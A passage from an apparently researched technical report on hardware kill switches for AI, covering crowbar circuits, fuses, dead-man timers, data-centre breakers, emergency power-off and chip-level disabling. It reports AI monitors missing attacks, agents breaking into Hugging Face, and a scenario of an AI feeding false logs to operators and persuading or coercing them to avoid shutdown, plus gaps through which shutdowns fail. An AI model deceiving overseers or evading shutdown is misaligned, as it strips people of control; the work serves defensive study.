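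The fuse's clearing I²t must stay below the thyristor's limit. *Device Protection* describes a good match for a thyristor that carries an average of 30 A in a 415 V AC circuit. A 35 A fast fuse clears a short circuit in 3.5 ms and lets through 216 A²s. The thyristor can withstand about 1,180 A²s over that time, more than five times as much. The peak current through the fuse is 500 A, half of what the thyristor can take.

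The thyristor on the 5 V rail in the earlier crowbar example has a smaller margin. Its limit was 128 A²s, and the discharge of the rail's capacitors used about 10 A²s of that. If the supply then drives 100 A through it, the thyristor reaches its limit in about 12 ms. A fuse with a melting I²t of 100 A²s would need at least 10 ms to melt at that current, and longer to extinguish its arc. The thyristor might survive, but a designer could not count on it. *Device Protection* notes that in fast clearing the arcing I²t can be considerably larger than the melting I²t, and that it grows with the supply voltage.

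This explains why onsemi says the fuse in a crowbar circuit is meant to prevent a fire, not to save the thyristor. To save the thyristor, a fuse would need a lower I²t than the thyristor, a continuous rating high enough for normal operation, and the ability to clear the supply's full short-circuit current. onsemi warns that such a fuse is quite expensive and may not exist. Elsewhere in the same note, however, it recommends a fuse or circuit breaker to protect the thyristor, the load or both.

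Eaton sells high-speed fuses specifically for thyristors, so matching a fuse to a thyristor is possible, at least in industrial equipment. On a cheap low-voltage supply, choosing a larger thyristor may be easier. A crowbar thyristor conducts only during a fault, so the extra size wastes no power in normal operation.

MOSFET crowbars are harder to protect. *Device Protection* says transistors usually fail from overcurrent before any fuse can clear the fault. A fast fuse can still limit the damage. Eaton notes that without one, the package around the silicon may burst and injure someone. To save the MOSFET itself, a designer needs an electronic switch that disconnects the supply within microseconds.

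### When the fuse never blows

A supply that limits its current below the fuse's melting level will never blow the fuse. According to Littelfuse, a fuse listed by UL, an American safety certification body, must open within an hour at 135% of its rated current, and a listed fuse of up to 30 A must open within two minutes at 200%. For a 20 A fuse, those currents are 27 A and 40 A. If the supply limits its current to 22 A, the crowbar can hold the rail shorted indefinitely while the fuse stays intact.

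Whether a fuse opens can also depend on which standard it meets. At 140% of its rating, a UL-listed fuse must open within an hour, but one class of small fuse under the international standard IEC 60127 should hold, because it must not open during a test at 150%.

The same crowbar can blow the fuse on one supply and require only a reset on another. Anyone who wants an irreversible shutdown has to check that the supply can deliver enough current to melt the fuse link, including when it runs on batteries.

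### Three devices called fuses

Engineers use the word "fuse" for three different devices, and only the melting link cuts the power irreversibly.

Manufacturers sell a resettable protection chip under the name "eFuse". Elliott (2020) explains in *Electronic Fuses* that such a circuit measures the current, often as the voltage across a small resistor, and turns off a transistor when the current passes a set limit. It is far faster and more precise than a wire fuse. Elliott finds it fairly easy to disconnect a load in under 10 µs at an overload of only 10%.

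When an eFuse disconnects the load, the current drops to zero, so the circuit needs a latch to keep the eFuse from reconnecting the load immediately. The latch normally loses its state when the power goes off, so switching the supply off and on reconnects the load. A backup battery can preserve the latch's state, but Elliott calls this very uncommon. The eFuse's transistor can also fail, usually as a short circuit, which leaves the load connected. Elliott therefore considers a wire fuse mandatory as a backup.

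A one-time-programmable fuse is a microscopic memory element on a chip. In a common type, a programming current permanently raises the resistance of a narrow conductor. An antifuse starts as an insulator, and a programming voltage creates a permanent conducting path through it. Other circuits on the chip read either kind as a 0 or a 1. The chip's supply current does not flow through the element, so programming it records a state without cutting the power. Chip makers often call these elements eFuses too.

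Samsung uses such a fuse in many Galaxy phones as part of its Knox security system. If someone starts the phone with unapproved system software, the phone permanently sets a fuse called the warranty bit. The phone still works, but it can no longer use the Knox area for protected work data, even if the owner reinstalls the original software. An antifuse could similarly disable an AI accelerator, but only if other circuits on the chip check the antifuse and stop the chip from running once it is set.

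### A scale of irreversibility

The table arranges protective devices in five steps by how hard it is to get the equipment running again, from easiest to hardest.

| Step | What restores operation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-resetting | The fault ends | Gas discharge tube after a lightning surge |
| 2. Latched until power is cycled | Someone or something switches the supply off and on | Polymer resettable fuse; typical eFuse chip; crowbar on a current-limited supply |
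| 3. Reset by hand on site | A person operates a lever or switch | Manual circuit breaker |
| 4. Part replaced | A person fits a spare part | Crowbar with a melting fuse |
| 5. Chip destroyed | A new chip takes the place of the old one | Processor after a severe overvoltage |

A gas discharge tube stops conducting once the surge has passed, and the equipment behind it may need no attention at all.

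Once a polymer resettable fuse trips, it stays tripped until the power goes off. *Device Protection* describes it as a sheet of plastic filled with carbon particles, which form conducting chains when the plastic is cool. Excess current heats the plastic until its crystal structure breaks down and it expands. The particles move apart, and the resistance rises by many orders of magnitude. The small current that still flows keeps the plastic hot. When the power goes off, the plastic cools, the chains re-form, and the device conducts again.

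A manual circuit breaker separates its contacts with a spring, and someone has to push the lever back to close them. Some large breakers have a motor that can close them on a remote command. A device's place on the scale therefore depends on how engineers have installed it. For example, a latched eFuse is easy to reset remotely if software can switch its power supply.

A crowbar with a melting fuse belongs at the fourth step. After it fires, a technician has to replace the fuse and repair whatever caused the overvoltage, or the new fuse will blow too. The circuit destroys a cheap fuse to protect expensive parts, which in an AI server can include accelerators worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

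Old telephone equipment combined the crowbar and the sacrificial part in a device called a heat coil. In one type, a small solder joint holds back a spring-loaded contact. A sustained excess current melts the solder, and the released contact shorts the line. The coil does not reset, so someone has to replace or repair it.

Software cannot undo a shutdown at the fourth step if the fuse carries the machine's only supply of power. A person with a spare fuse can undo it in minutes, and a careless person can fit a fuse with too high a rating or bridge the holder with wire.

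At the fifth step, a severe overvoltage destroys the processor, which is the expensive part, and no reset or new fuse will repair it. A crowbar exists to prevent this damage, so a device meant to destroy a chip by overvoltage would first have to disable or overpower the chip's own protection. The destruction is permanent only for the chip, because the machine can run again once someone installs a replacement.

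## What turns a protective circuit into a kill switch

An overvoltage crowbar senses only the voltage on a supply rail. An AI agent that breaks into a company's network runs on the same voltage as one that summarises a report, so a crowbar on its supply would not fire. A crowbar can serve as a kill switch only if engineers add a trigger controlled by a person or device that can tell dangerous activity from normal work.

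### Five parts

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, describe a kill switch as a way for an organisation to rapidly shut down a process that it believes is contributing to ongoing harm. They compare it to the safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when conditions become hazardous. Any such system needs five parts, and an ordinary crowbar circuit has its own version of each:

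| Part | Function | In an overvoltage crowbar | In a kill switch for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Observes the system | Resistors that sample the rail voltage | A monitoring program, a meter or a person |
| Trigger | Starts the shutdown | A comparison with a fixed reference voltage | An automatic rule or a human decision |
| Signal path | Carries the command | A short copper track | A cable or network, perhaps between organisations |
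| Actuator | Stops the system | A thyristor, usually with a fuse | The same, or a relay or breaker |
| Latch | Keeps the system off | The thyristor's own latching, or the melted fuse | The same, or a mechanical lock |

A kill switch can reuse the crowbar's actuator and latch with little change, but it needs a new sensor and trigger, and usually a much longer signal path. That path can run through several companies. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the organisation with technical control over a shutdown mechanism may not be the one that developed the AI system. Whoever orders the shutdown has to know where the incident originates, who controls the relevant mechanism and how to reach them. Someone then has to check that the shutdown worked.

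### Detecting dangerous behaviour

Voltage is easy to measure and data sheets list its limits, but dangerous behaviour has no comparable scale. AI companies therefore use other AI models to look for it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes how two companies do this.

At OpenAI, an AI monitor reads an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and alerts staff when the agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they find within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it made that judgement in hindsight, after studying the incident.

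Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial, caught eight in every trial, and caught the other twelve only in some trials. METR, a research nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

A fuse controlled by such a monitor would fail to blow in the cases the monitor misses, and it would also blow on false alarms. A monitor that checks a million agent sessions a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000 would raise ten false alarms a day. Staff can review a paused session and let the work continue, but if each alarm blows a fuse, technicians have ten machines a day to repair, and every other job on those machines stops too. This is a strong reason to put a person between the monitor and an irreversible actuator,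 although Axios reports that OpenAI is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

### Firing a crowbar on command

The electrical connection is simpler than detection. The MC3423, the onsemi sensing chip described earlier, has a remote activation input that can fire its thyristor on command. The chip works normally when this input is below 0.8 V and fires the thyristor when the input is above 2.0 V, regardless of the rail voltage. A logic chip or a push button with a few extra parts can supply that signal.

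onsemi suggests using this input to shut down several power supplies in sequence after a system fault. The chip also has an output that indicates when it has fired, and with one added transistor this output can activate the next MC3423. A single command can therefore spread along a chain of supplies. So can a single false trip, and a broken link protects everything beyond it from the command.

The chip needs a supply of 4.5 to 36 V, so the 12 V rail on a computer board can power it but a 0.8 V core rail cannot. For higher voltages, up to 800 V, onsemi gives a circuit in which a resistor and a Zener diode supply the chip with about 10 V.

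Processor regulators already produce a signal that can fire a crowbar, such as the fault pin output of the TPS53647 controller described earlier. Texas Instruments (2015) lists four faults that activate the pin: a shorted high-side MOSFET, excessive temperature, an output overvoltage and an input overcurrent. All four occur in the power supply or its load, and none depends on what the processor is computing.

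A designer could still use the same wiring for a kill switch. The fault pin is an open-drain output, so it can pull a line to ground but needs a resistor to pull it back up. Several devices can share such a line, and any one of them can pull it low. A stop button on the fault line would therefore fire the same thyristor that a failed regulator does.

### When a wire breaks

A crowbar is an energise-to-trip device, which means it needs power and an intact signal path to act. If the wire to the thyristor's gate breaks, the crowbar cannot fire and the machine keeps running. With a de-energise-to-trip device, a continuous signal keeps the machine running, and the loss of that signal stops it. The usual example is a relay, a switch in which current through a coil holds the contacts together against a spring. When the current stops, the spring pulls the contacts apart.

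Broken wires, loose connectors and dead power supplies all remove a signal. De-energise-to-trip designs turn these failures into shutdowns, whereas energise-to-trip designs leave them hidden. If an operator has 10,000 machines and the control wire to each breaks on average once in 50 years, about 200 wires break every year. De-energise-to-trip relays would cause about 200 false trips a year. With energise-to-trip crowbars, about 200 machines a year would lose their kill switch without anyone knowing until the next inspection or emergency.

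Whether 200 false trips are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. A technician can repair the wire and reset the relay. If losing the signal blew a fuse or destroyed a processor, a broken wire would cause expensive damage. This favours de-energise-to-trip for reversible shutdowns and energise-to-trip for irreversible ones, but it also makes the irreversible device more likely to fail unnoticed.

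Real parts often mix energise-to-trip and de-energise-to-trip design. The MC3423's remote activation input has a small current source that pulls it high, so the controlling device has to hold the input low to prevent firing. If the wire breaks, the input should rise and fire the crowbar. If the wire touches ground, the input stays low and no remote command gets through. In both cases, the connection from the chip to the thyristor is still energise-to-trip. The chip can draw its power from the rail it protects, in which case losing its supply matters less because a dead rail leaves nothing to shut down.

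Texas Instruments says that designers typically connect the pull-up resistor on the TPS53647's fault pin to the controller's own 3.3 V output. If the controller loses power, that output collapses and the line goes low, which looks like a fault. If a designer connects the resistor to a separate supply instead, the line stays high when the controller loses power, and the regulator appears healthy.

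The same controller has an enable pin that behaves more like a relay. The regulator runs while the signal is above 0.8 V and turns off when the signal falls below 0.3 V. Raising the signal again turns the regulator back on, so a kill switch that used this pin would need a separate latch. Relays can also fail dangerously, because a large current can weld the contacts together so that the spring cannot open them. A relay in the feed with a crowbar behind it covers more failures than either device alone.

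### Dead-man designs

A dead-man switch applies the de-energise principle to human action. It stops a machine unless someone keeps acting to let it run, as a train driver does by holding down a pedal. For an AI cluster, the simplest version is a mechanical timer that controls a relay in the power feed. If an operator doesn't reset the timer at set intervals, the relay opens and cuts the power. A system that runs on batteries would have the same property if only a person could recharge or replace them. In 2024 the Center for New American Security, a think tank, proposed chip licences that apply a similar idea inside the processor.

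This design is attractive because nobody has to detect danger or send an order. It works even if the staff are locked out, incapacitated or cut off from the site. It also works if they cannot agree on what to do, as long as the person with the key does not renew the power in the meantime.

A shorter reset interval stops a dangerous system sooner but causes more accidental shutdowns, because operators have more chances to forget. With a daily reset, a system that turns dangerous at a random moment runs for another 12 hours on average and up to 24. With an hourly reset, the average is 30 minutes. If an operator misses one reset in 1,000, daily resets cause an accidental shutdown about once every three years, and hourly resets cause about nine a year.

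The main weakness is that a reset doesn't show that the system is safe, only that someone reset the timer. A person who resets it every day for a year without incident may stop checking the system first. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a capable AI system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown, or falsify their monitoring so that nothing appears wrong. In the paper's illustrative scenario, an agent built for commercial cyber operations gains access to a few hundred organisations over several weeks while supplying false logs to the firm that runs it. That firm would have had no reason to let a weekly timer run out.

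Adding more operators to a dead-man switch has limited benefit. If any one of three operators can reset the timer, accidental shutdowns become very rare, but an attacker needs to deceive only one operator to keep the power on. If all three must agree, the attacker has to deceive all of them, but accidental shutdowns become about three times as common as with one operator. Even then, three people who read the same false logs will probably reach the same wrong conclusion. A dead-man switch therefore still depends on detection, because the operators need a source of information that the AI system cannot alter.

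### The Immediate Action System

On 19 November 2025, Sean Sheppard, who works alone as Covenant Architects, released the design for his Immediate Action System, an AI kill switch built around crowbars. *The Partnership Covenant* (Covenant Architects, 2025) describes a small guard chip, physically separate from the AI hardware, that cuts all power to a superintelligent system's cluster within 10 nanoseconds (ns) if it detects forbidden behaviour. The design has no software, firmware or network port, and it relies on "one-shot crowbar SCRs", which are thyristors that fire once.

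In *Immediate Action System*, Sheppard sought $150,000 through the funding site Manifund. The largest item was $80,000–120,000 for a prototype board with a power stage made of gallium nitride, a semiconductor suited to fast switching. He planned to finish the board and have a third party verify it by the first quarter of 2026. Manifund lists the project as not funded, with $0 raised, and Sheppard's profile there mentions the board only as a plan. The Partnership Covenant Project's website presents a finished "constitutional" text for superintelligence, which it says three chatbots tested, but mentions no built hardware. There is no sign of a working prototype, so the speed claim has to be judged by calculation.

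Distance is one limit. An electrical signal in a cable travels roughly 20 cm per nanosecond, so in 10 ns it covers 2 m, about the height of a rack. A signal from a single guard chip could not reach most of a cluster in that time. To act on the whole cluster within 10 ns, Sheppard's design would need many guard chips, each close to the hardware it controls and able to detect the forbidden behaviour by itself.

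A thyristor is also too slow. With the typical limit of 200 A per microsecond given earlier, the current after 10 ns is:

I = 200 A/µs × 0.01 µs = 2 A

A 120 kW rack draws about 2,400 A at 50 V, so the thyristor would take 12 µs to reach even the rack's normal current. The MC3423 would add at least 0.5 µs before the thyristor began to conduct.

To remove power from the load, a crowbar also has to drain the capacitors on the rail. For 10,000 µF charged to 50 V, the average current needed to do this in 10 ns is:

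I = CV/t = (0.010 × 50) ÷ 0.00000001 = 50 million A

No switch could carry that current, and the wiring's inductance would limit it even if one could. With a very low inductance of 10 nH in the path, 50 V can raise the current to only 50 A in 10 ns.

The gallium-nitride stage is more promising, because a transistor of this kind can turn off within nanoseconds. Placed in series with the feed, it would not have to short-circuit anything. Its difficulty is that inductance resists a sudden stop as well as a sudden start. If one switch interrupted 2,400 A in 10 ns, the same 10 nH would produce a spike of:

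V = L × I/t = 10 nH × 2,400 A ÷ 10 ns = 2,400 V

If the current were divided among 72 switches, one for each GPU in the rack, each switch would carry about 33 A and be exposed to a 33 V spike. A designer could plausibly handle that, so cutting the feed within 10 ns of a signal may be achievable on a single board.

The processors would still not stop in 10 ns, because the capacitors on their side of the switch would keep supplying them. At 50 V, 10,000 µF holds 12.5 joules, enough to run the 120 kW rack for up to 0.1 ms, which is 10,000 times the claimed time. Moving the switch to the core rail shortens the delay but does not remove it. If a processor draws 1,000 A from 1,000 µF of local capacitance, the rail voltage falls by only 0.01 V in 10 ns, which is within its normal tolerance.

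A delay of 0.1 ms would hardly matter, since OpenAI's staff have up to 30 minutes to assess an alarm. Sheppard's more useful idea is to put the actuator where the AI system's software cannot reach it, which works just as well at a thousandth of the speed. The sensor is the harder problem. Covenant Architects' examples of forbidden behaviour include runaway training and attempts at self-modification. A guard chip with no software input could measure current, voltage or temperature, but an authorised training run and a forbidden one can produce the same readings. If a monitoring program sent the signal to fire instead, the kill switch would again depend on software that the AI system might be able to deceive or disable.

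## Cutting power to an AI data centre

Every data centre already has breakers that can cut its power, so no new device is needed. Which breaker to open matters more, because data centres contain a lot of equipment designed to keep the computers running through a power failure, and that equipment works just as well against a deliberate cut.

### What each cut leaves running

Opening the breaker at the utility feed only switches the data centre to backup power, as a blackout would. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, published in January 2025, describes the usual sequence, in which batteries in the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over instantly and the backup generators follow. In another design, a flywheel carries the load while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

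The generators run until their fuel is gone. A large diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, so a 100 MW site uses about 600,000 litres a day. With regular fuel deliveries, the site could run indefinitely.

Microsoft's Atlanta AI site has no generators or UPS systems for its GPUs and relies instead on a very dependable grid connection, according to the company's *Infinite scale* (2025). Cutting the utility feed there would stop the GPUs almost at once. At a site with its own power station, opening the utility breaker might have no effect.

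To stop the computers at a site with backup power, someone has to cut the supply between the UPS and the racks. The number of breakers involved depends on the design. NERC puts a centralised UPS at 2–5 MW, so a 100 MW site would have 20 to 50 of them. Rack-level units supply only 3–4 kW each, so the same site would need at least 25,000, and no central breaker could disconnect their batteries, which sit next to the computers.

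Redundant wiring is another obstacle. According to Huntington and Tu, the current design for NVIDIA's racks has four power feeds, any three of which can carry the full load. Disconnecting one feed leaves the rack running, so a reliable shutdown has to disconnect all four.

Cutting power to one row of racks leaves the other rows running. In NVIDIA's plans for 800 V DC, a cabinet at the end of a row supplies up to 2 MW through breakers with a shunt trip, a coil that opens the breaker when it receives current. A shunt trip makes remote shutdown easy, but it needs current to work, so a broken control wire disables it without warning.

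The planned connection between the row and each 800 V rack is better suited to a kill switch. A contactor, a heavy-duty relay, stays open unless it receives a signal that the rack's plug is locked in place. This keeps technicians from unplugging a live cable. Pressing a stop button wired into the same signal path would shut down the rack, as would a broken wire.

The last place to cut power is the circuit board. *Addressing challenges in data-center power delivery with 800V high-voltage DC architectures* (Morroni, 2025) lists solid-state relays and hot-swap circuits among the parts an 800 V system needs. A hot-swap circuit connects a board to a live supply gradually and can also disconnect it. Disconnecting individual boards is a precise way to stop a few processors, but a site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 has about 1,400 racks, each with many boards. Shutting down the whole site this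 way would require a working signal path to every board.

### How long the stored energy lasts

Even a cut close to the computers leaves some energy behind it. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a rack whose power supplies contain 65 joules of capacitor storage per GPU, which smooths out swings in demand. If each GPU draws 1.4 kW, the storage lasts:

t = E/P = 65 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 0.046 s = 46 ms

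The capacitors also feed the rack's other components, so using the whole rack's power gives a better estimate of how long their energy lasts. A rack of 72 GPUs stores 72 × 65 = 4,680 J, which lasts 39 ms at 120 kW. At 30% of that load, roughly what an idle rack draws, it lasts 130 ms. The real times are shorter because the converters stop working before the capacitors are empty.

NVIDIA's first 800 V power rack stores slightly more. Each 18.3 kW supply holds 1,200 J, enough for about 66 ms at full load. Huntington and Tu also describe an optional set of four battery units that can deliver 80 kW for 60 seconds. With these batteries, a rack drawing up to 80 kW could keep working for up to a minute after someone cuts power to its row.

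| Where power is cut | What keeps running | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Utility feed, with UPS and generators | The whole site | Hours or days, depending on fuel |
| Utility feed, if the generators fail to start | The whole site, on batteries | Typically minutes |
| Output of a centralised UPS | The racks it feeds | Tens of milliseconds, or about a minute with rack batteries |
| Feed to one row or rack | That row or rack | The same |
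| | All other rows and racks | Indefinitely |
| Input of one board | That board | Less than a millisecond |
| | All other boards | Indefinitely |

At 120 kW per rack, each GPU's share of five minutes of battery power is 500,000 J, nearly 8,000 times what the capacitors hold. A day on generators supplies about two million times the capacitors' energy.

A 39 ms delay hardly matters for most purposes, but a delay of a minute might. The 200-gigabyte model described earlier would take four seconds to copy over a 400-gigabit-per-second network link, if the network equipment still had power. An operator worried about a model being copied should therefore disconnect the network before the power, or cut the power on the computers' side of every battery.

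### Why a breaker suits this scale better than a crowbar

A crowbar could in principle shut down a row or a whole hall by short-circuiting the bus, the heavy conductor that supplies it. The resulting surge on a large bus can injure people and start a fire, whereas one thyristor and one fuse can handle the surge on a 5 V rail.

Suppose the batteries and converters on an 800 V bus can drive 50,000 A into a short circuit. The magnetic force between two parallel conductors 10 cm apart would then be about 5,000 newtons per metre, equivalent to the weight of half a tonne. If the force or the heat breaks a joint, the current continues through the air as an arc. A source with these figures has an internal resistance of 800 ÷ 50,000 = 0.016 Ω, and the most power it can deliver to an arc is:

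P = V²/4R = 800² ÷ (4 × 0.016) = 10 million W

Such an arc releases up to 200,000 J in 20 ms, about as much energy as 48 grams of TNT. This release, which electricians call an arc flash, can spray molten metal, burn anyone nearby and ignite insulation.

How bad the damage is depends on the let-through energy, which engineers measure as the I²t that passes before a protective device stops the current. Huntington and Tu report that conventional moulded-case breakers may take up to about 20 ms to clear a fault. For a steady 50,000 A:

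I²t = 50,000² × 0.020 = 50 million A²s

The large Dynex thyristor described earlier withstands a 10 ms pulse peaking at 35,000 A, or about 6 million A²s if the pulse is a half-sine. The crowbar would fail long before the breaker opened.

A solid-state breaker, which interrupts the current with semiconductors instead of moving contacts, does far better because it acts before the current can build up. With 10 µH of inductance in the path, the fault current rises at up to 80 A per microsecond, so if the breaker opens after 0.1 ms, the current has reached less than 8,000 A and the let-through energy is only about 2,000 A²s. NVIDIA is developing such breakers for 125 A and 1,250 A, but Huntington and Tu expect the first installations to use mechanical ones because supply and certification of solid-state breakers are lagging.

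Direct current is harder for any mechanical device to interrupt, because it has no zero crossings to help put out the arc. On an 800 V DC bus, the breaker has to raise the arc's voltage above 800 V, as a fuse does. It typically stretches the arc and drives it into a stack of metal plates, which split it into many short arcs, each adding a few tens of volts. Huntington and Tu warn that arcs in series with the load, such as one at a loose connector, are a further danger. These arcs do not draw extra current, so a fuse or an ordinary breaker does not respond to them.

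The main argument against a crowbar here is that short-circuiting the bus cuts the power only by making a fuse or breaker open. A shunt trip can open the same breaker directly, so the breaker interrupts the normal load current of perhaps 1,250 A instead of a short-circuit current of 50,000 A. A technician can then close it again without replacing anything.

Crowbars may also become less effective as 800 V systems spread. Huntington and Tu want every source on the bus, including batteries, to limit its fault current to reduce arc flash. If a source limited its short-circuit current to little more than its normal current, a crowbar might never blow the fuse.

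Crowbars still have two uses at this scale. They can discharge capacitors after a breaker has disconnected them from the supply, and they can back up a breaker whose contacts have welded shut, as long as an upstream fuse can interrupt the current.

### Emergency power-off

Many computer rooms already have a manual kill switch, called an emergency power-off (EPO). In the United States, it comes from Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, which allows more flexible wiring in computer rooms, including in spaces that carry cooling air. This wiring adds to the fire risk. EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained* says that, in return, the room must have a way to disconnect all its computer equipment and its dedicated cooling, and to close the fire and smoke dampers in the air ducts.

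The main purpose of an emergency power-off (EPO) system, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No*, is to protect firefighters from injury and electrocution. They need a quick way to make sure the power in a room is off before they use water there. Opening the main breaker is not enough, because the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) would keep the equipment live. According to EPI-AP, a company that audits data centres, an EPO commonly acts on the UPS and the generators, and a fire alarm panel can activate it.

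The server room described in UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* has a button under a protective cover at each exit. Pressing any one of them cuts power to every device and circuit in the room.

An emergency power-off (EPO) system has much of what an AI kill switch needs. It cuts power downstream of the backup supply, it works whether or not the computers respond to commands, and a person decides when to use it. However, it usually covers one room, so stopping a large site would mean pressing many buttons or wiring them together. Someone also has to be there to press the button, unless the operator adds a remote trigger, which an attacker could try to activate or block.

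TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?* reports that accidental presses, usually by people who mistook the button for a door release, have historically been a major cause of data-centre outages. It recommends clear labels and a lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm. To guard against deliberate misuse, Tarleton State University's *PE-10*, based on a US government security control, requires emergency shutoffs to be within reach of authorised staff and protected from everyone else.

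Some operators prefer to have no EPO button. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* says IT managers dread EPOs as single points of failure, and explains that a room wired under the code's ordinary rules does not need one. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) describes a change meant to reduce accidental and malicious shutdowns. It let owners negotiate a different location for the switch, or omit it if they met stricter conditions and provided another way to disconnect the power in a fire. Relying on EPOs as AI kill switches would mean asking the industry to reverse this trend.

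### Damage when the power returns

On 27 May 2017, British Airways lost its computer systems after an engineer disconnected a power supply at a data centre near Heathrow Airport. The outage stranded or delayed about 75,000 passengers, and the airline cancelled hundreds of flights over a holiday weekend. Its owner, IAG, first estimated the cost at £80 million, according to Data Center Knowledge's *British Airways Owner Says Data Center Outage Cost £80M*. The BBC's *British Airways owner IAG says IT chaos cost £58m* (2017) gives a later figure of £58 million (€65 million).

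The airline said the damage happened when the power returned, and was not caused by the cut itself. A surge overwhelmed the servers when the electricity came back, according to Fortune's *British Airways Says IT Collapse Came After Servers Were Hit* (2017). A spokesperson quoted in IT Pro's *British Airways sues data centre supplier for 2017 outage* blamed an "uncontrolled return of power".

The company that gave this explanation later sued its data-centre supplier over the outage, so it had an interest in how people understood the cause. Weiss and Katz (2017), in *British Airways*, noted at the time that nobody had explained how one engineer could do so much damage or why the backup system had failed.

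Even so, a hard restart is a known hazard, and carelessly closing a breaker to reverse a power cut may destroy hardware. Empty capacitors draw a large current when power returns, as the cold headlight filament did in the earlier example. If thousands of power supplies start together, the combined surge can trip breakers and make the voltage swing. Operators avoid this by restoring the cooling first and then switching on the racks in groups.

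### What survives the cut

An accelerator's working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second. Without power, the loaded model and any unfinished results are lost within seconds or minutes, though this takes longer if the chips are very cold.

Stored weights and checkpoints survive a power cut, and the drives that hold them may not lose power at all. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about large computing systems, describes a Microsoft site called Fairwater where the GPUs are in one building and the storage and general-purpose computers are in another. Cutting power to the GPU building would stop models from training or running there, but the files would stay online and programs on the general-purpose computers would keep running.

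Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that run a single training job together. The GPUs normally stay synchronised during training, so losing one site would probably stall the whole job. Engineers, or software with the necessary access, could then restart it on the remaining sites from a checkpoint. To end the job by cutting power, someone would have to cut it at every site and keep it off.

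### When many data centres drop off the grid

The output of generators has to match demand from moment to moment. If a large load suddenly disconnects, the generators speed up and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 Hz. The voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines.

NERC's review describes such an event in Virginia, where data centres are concentrated. On 10 July 2024, a surge protector failed on a 230,000 V line. The line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it, causing six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. The grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centres whose own protection had switched them to backup power. Many used a scheme that counts voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switches the site to backup power until someone manually switches it back. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip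 and stayed off for hours.

The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting it. NERC judged that neither change had endangered the grid, but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grew.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of twelve other states, lost about 3,800 MW of data-centre load after another line fault. Losing the first 2,970 MW raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. PJM took nine minutes to bring the balance between supply and demand back within its limits.

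In both events the data centres kept computing on backup power. The grid loses the same load whether a site shuts down or switches to its generators, so disconnecting many sites from the grid would cause the full disturbance without stopping the AI systems.

A coordinated emergency shutdown could be much larger than either event. PJM serves about 10,000 MW of large computing loads (PJM, 2026), roughly a tenth of its total demand on the morning of the July 2026 event. Losing all of that load at once would be a shock about 2.6 times as large as that event. The response would also be hard to predict. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* reports that grid models could not forecast how 77% of the data-centre load NERC evaluated would behave in a disturbance.

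Shutting down in stages would be gentler on the grid. Operators could disconnect 10,000 MW in ten minutes by cutting 100 MW every six seconds, but the last computers would run ten minutes longer. When a normal workload ends, NVIDIA's GB300 racks make idle GPUs burn power and then taper it off. A breaker that opens without warning bypasses this feature.

In May 2026, NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), calling on grid companies to address the risks from computing loads. In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file mandatory standards by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). The draft standards would cover computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 V or more (Walton, *Reliability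 standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). In November, NERC and PJM each sent proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026). PJM's would require large computing loads to stay connected through brief disturbances and would give existing sites at least a year to comply.

These proposals target unplanned disconnections, not deliberate emergency shutdowns. But PJM also plans to limit how fast a large load may change, and a kill switch that drops hundreds of megawatts at once could breach those limits unless the rules exempt emergencies.

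The same limits would matter when the power comes back. In POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues that data centres should reconnect to the grid in a planned sequence. After a regional shutdown, each site would have to switch on its racks in groups, and the grid operator would have to decide which sites could return and when.

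## Disabling or destroying the chip itself

Cutting the power to an accelerator stops it only while the power stays off, and only works if someone knows where the accelerator is. A stolen or smuggled chip will run on any suitable power supply. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the shutdown into the chip or its casing. Some designs destroy the chip, and others let it run only as long as someone outside keeps giving permission.

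### Destroying a chip when someone tampers with it

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report series for ARIA, a British government research agency, describe a way for AI developers to prove how they use their chips without revealing their models. A small added processor, called the guarantee processor, monitors the accelerator and can block computations that break rules the developer has agreed to. A sealed casing, called the secure enclosure, protects the guarantee processor from tampering. Blocking a computation does not damage the chip. The design's destructive mechanism is meant for cases where someone breaks into the enclosure to remove the rules.

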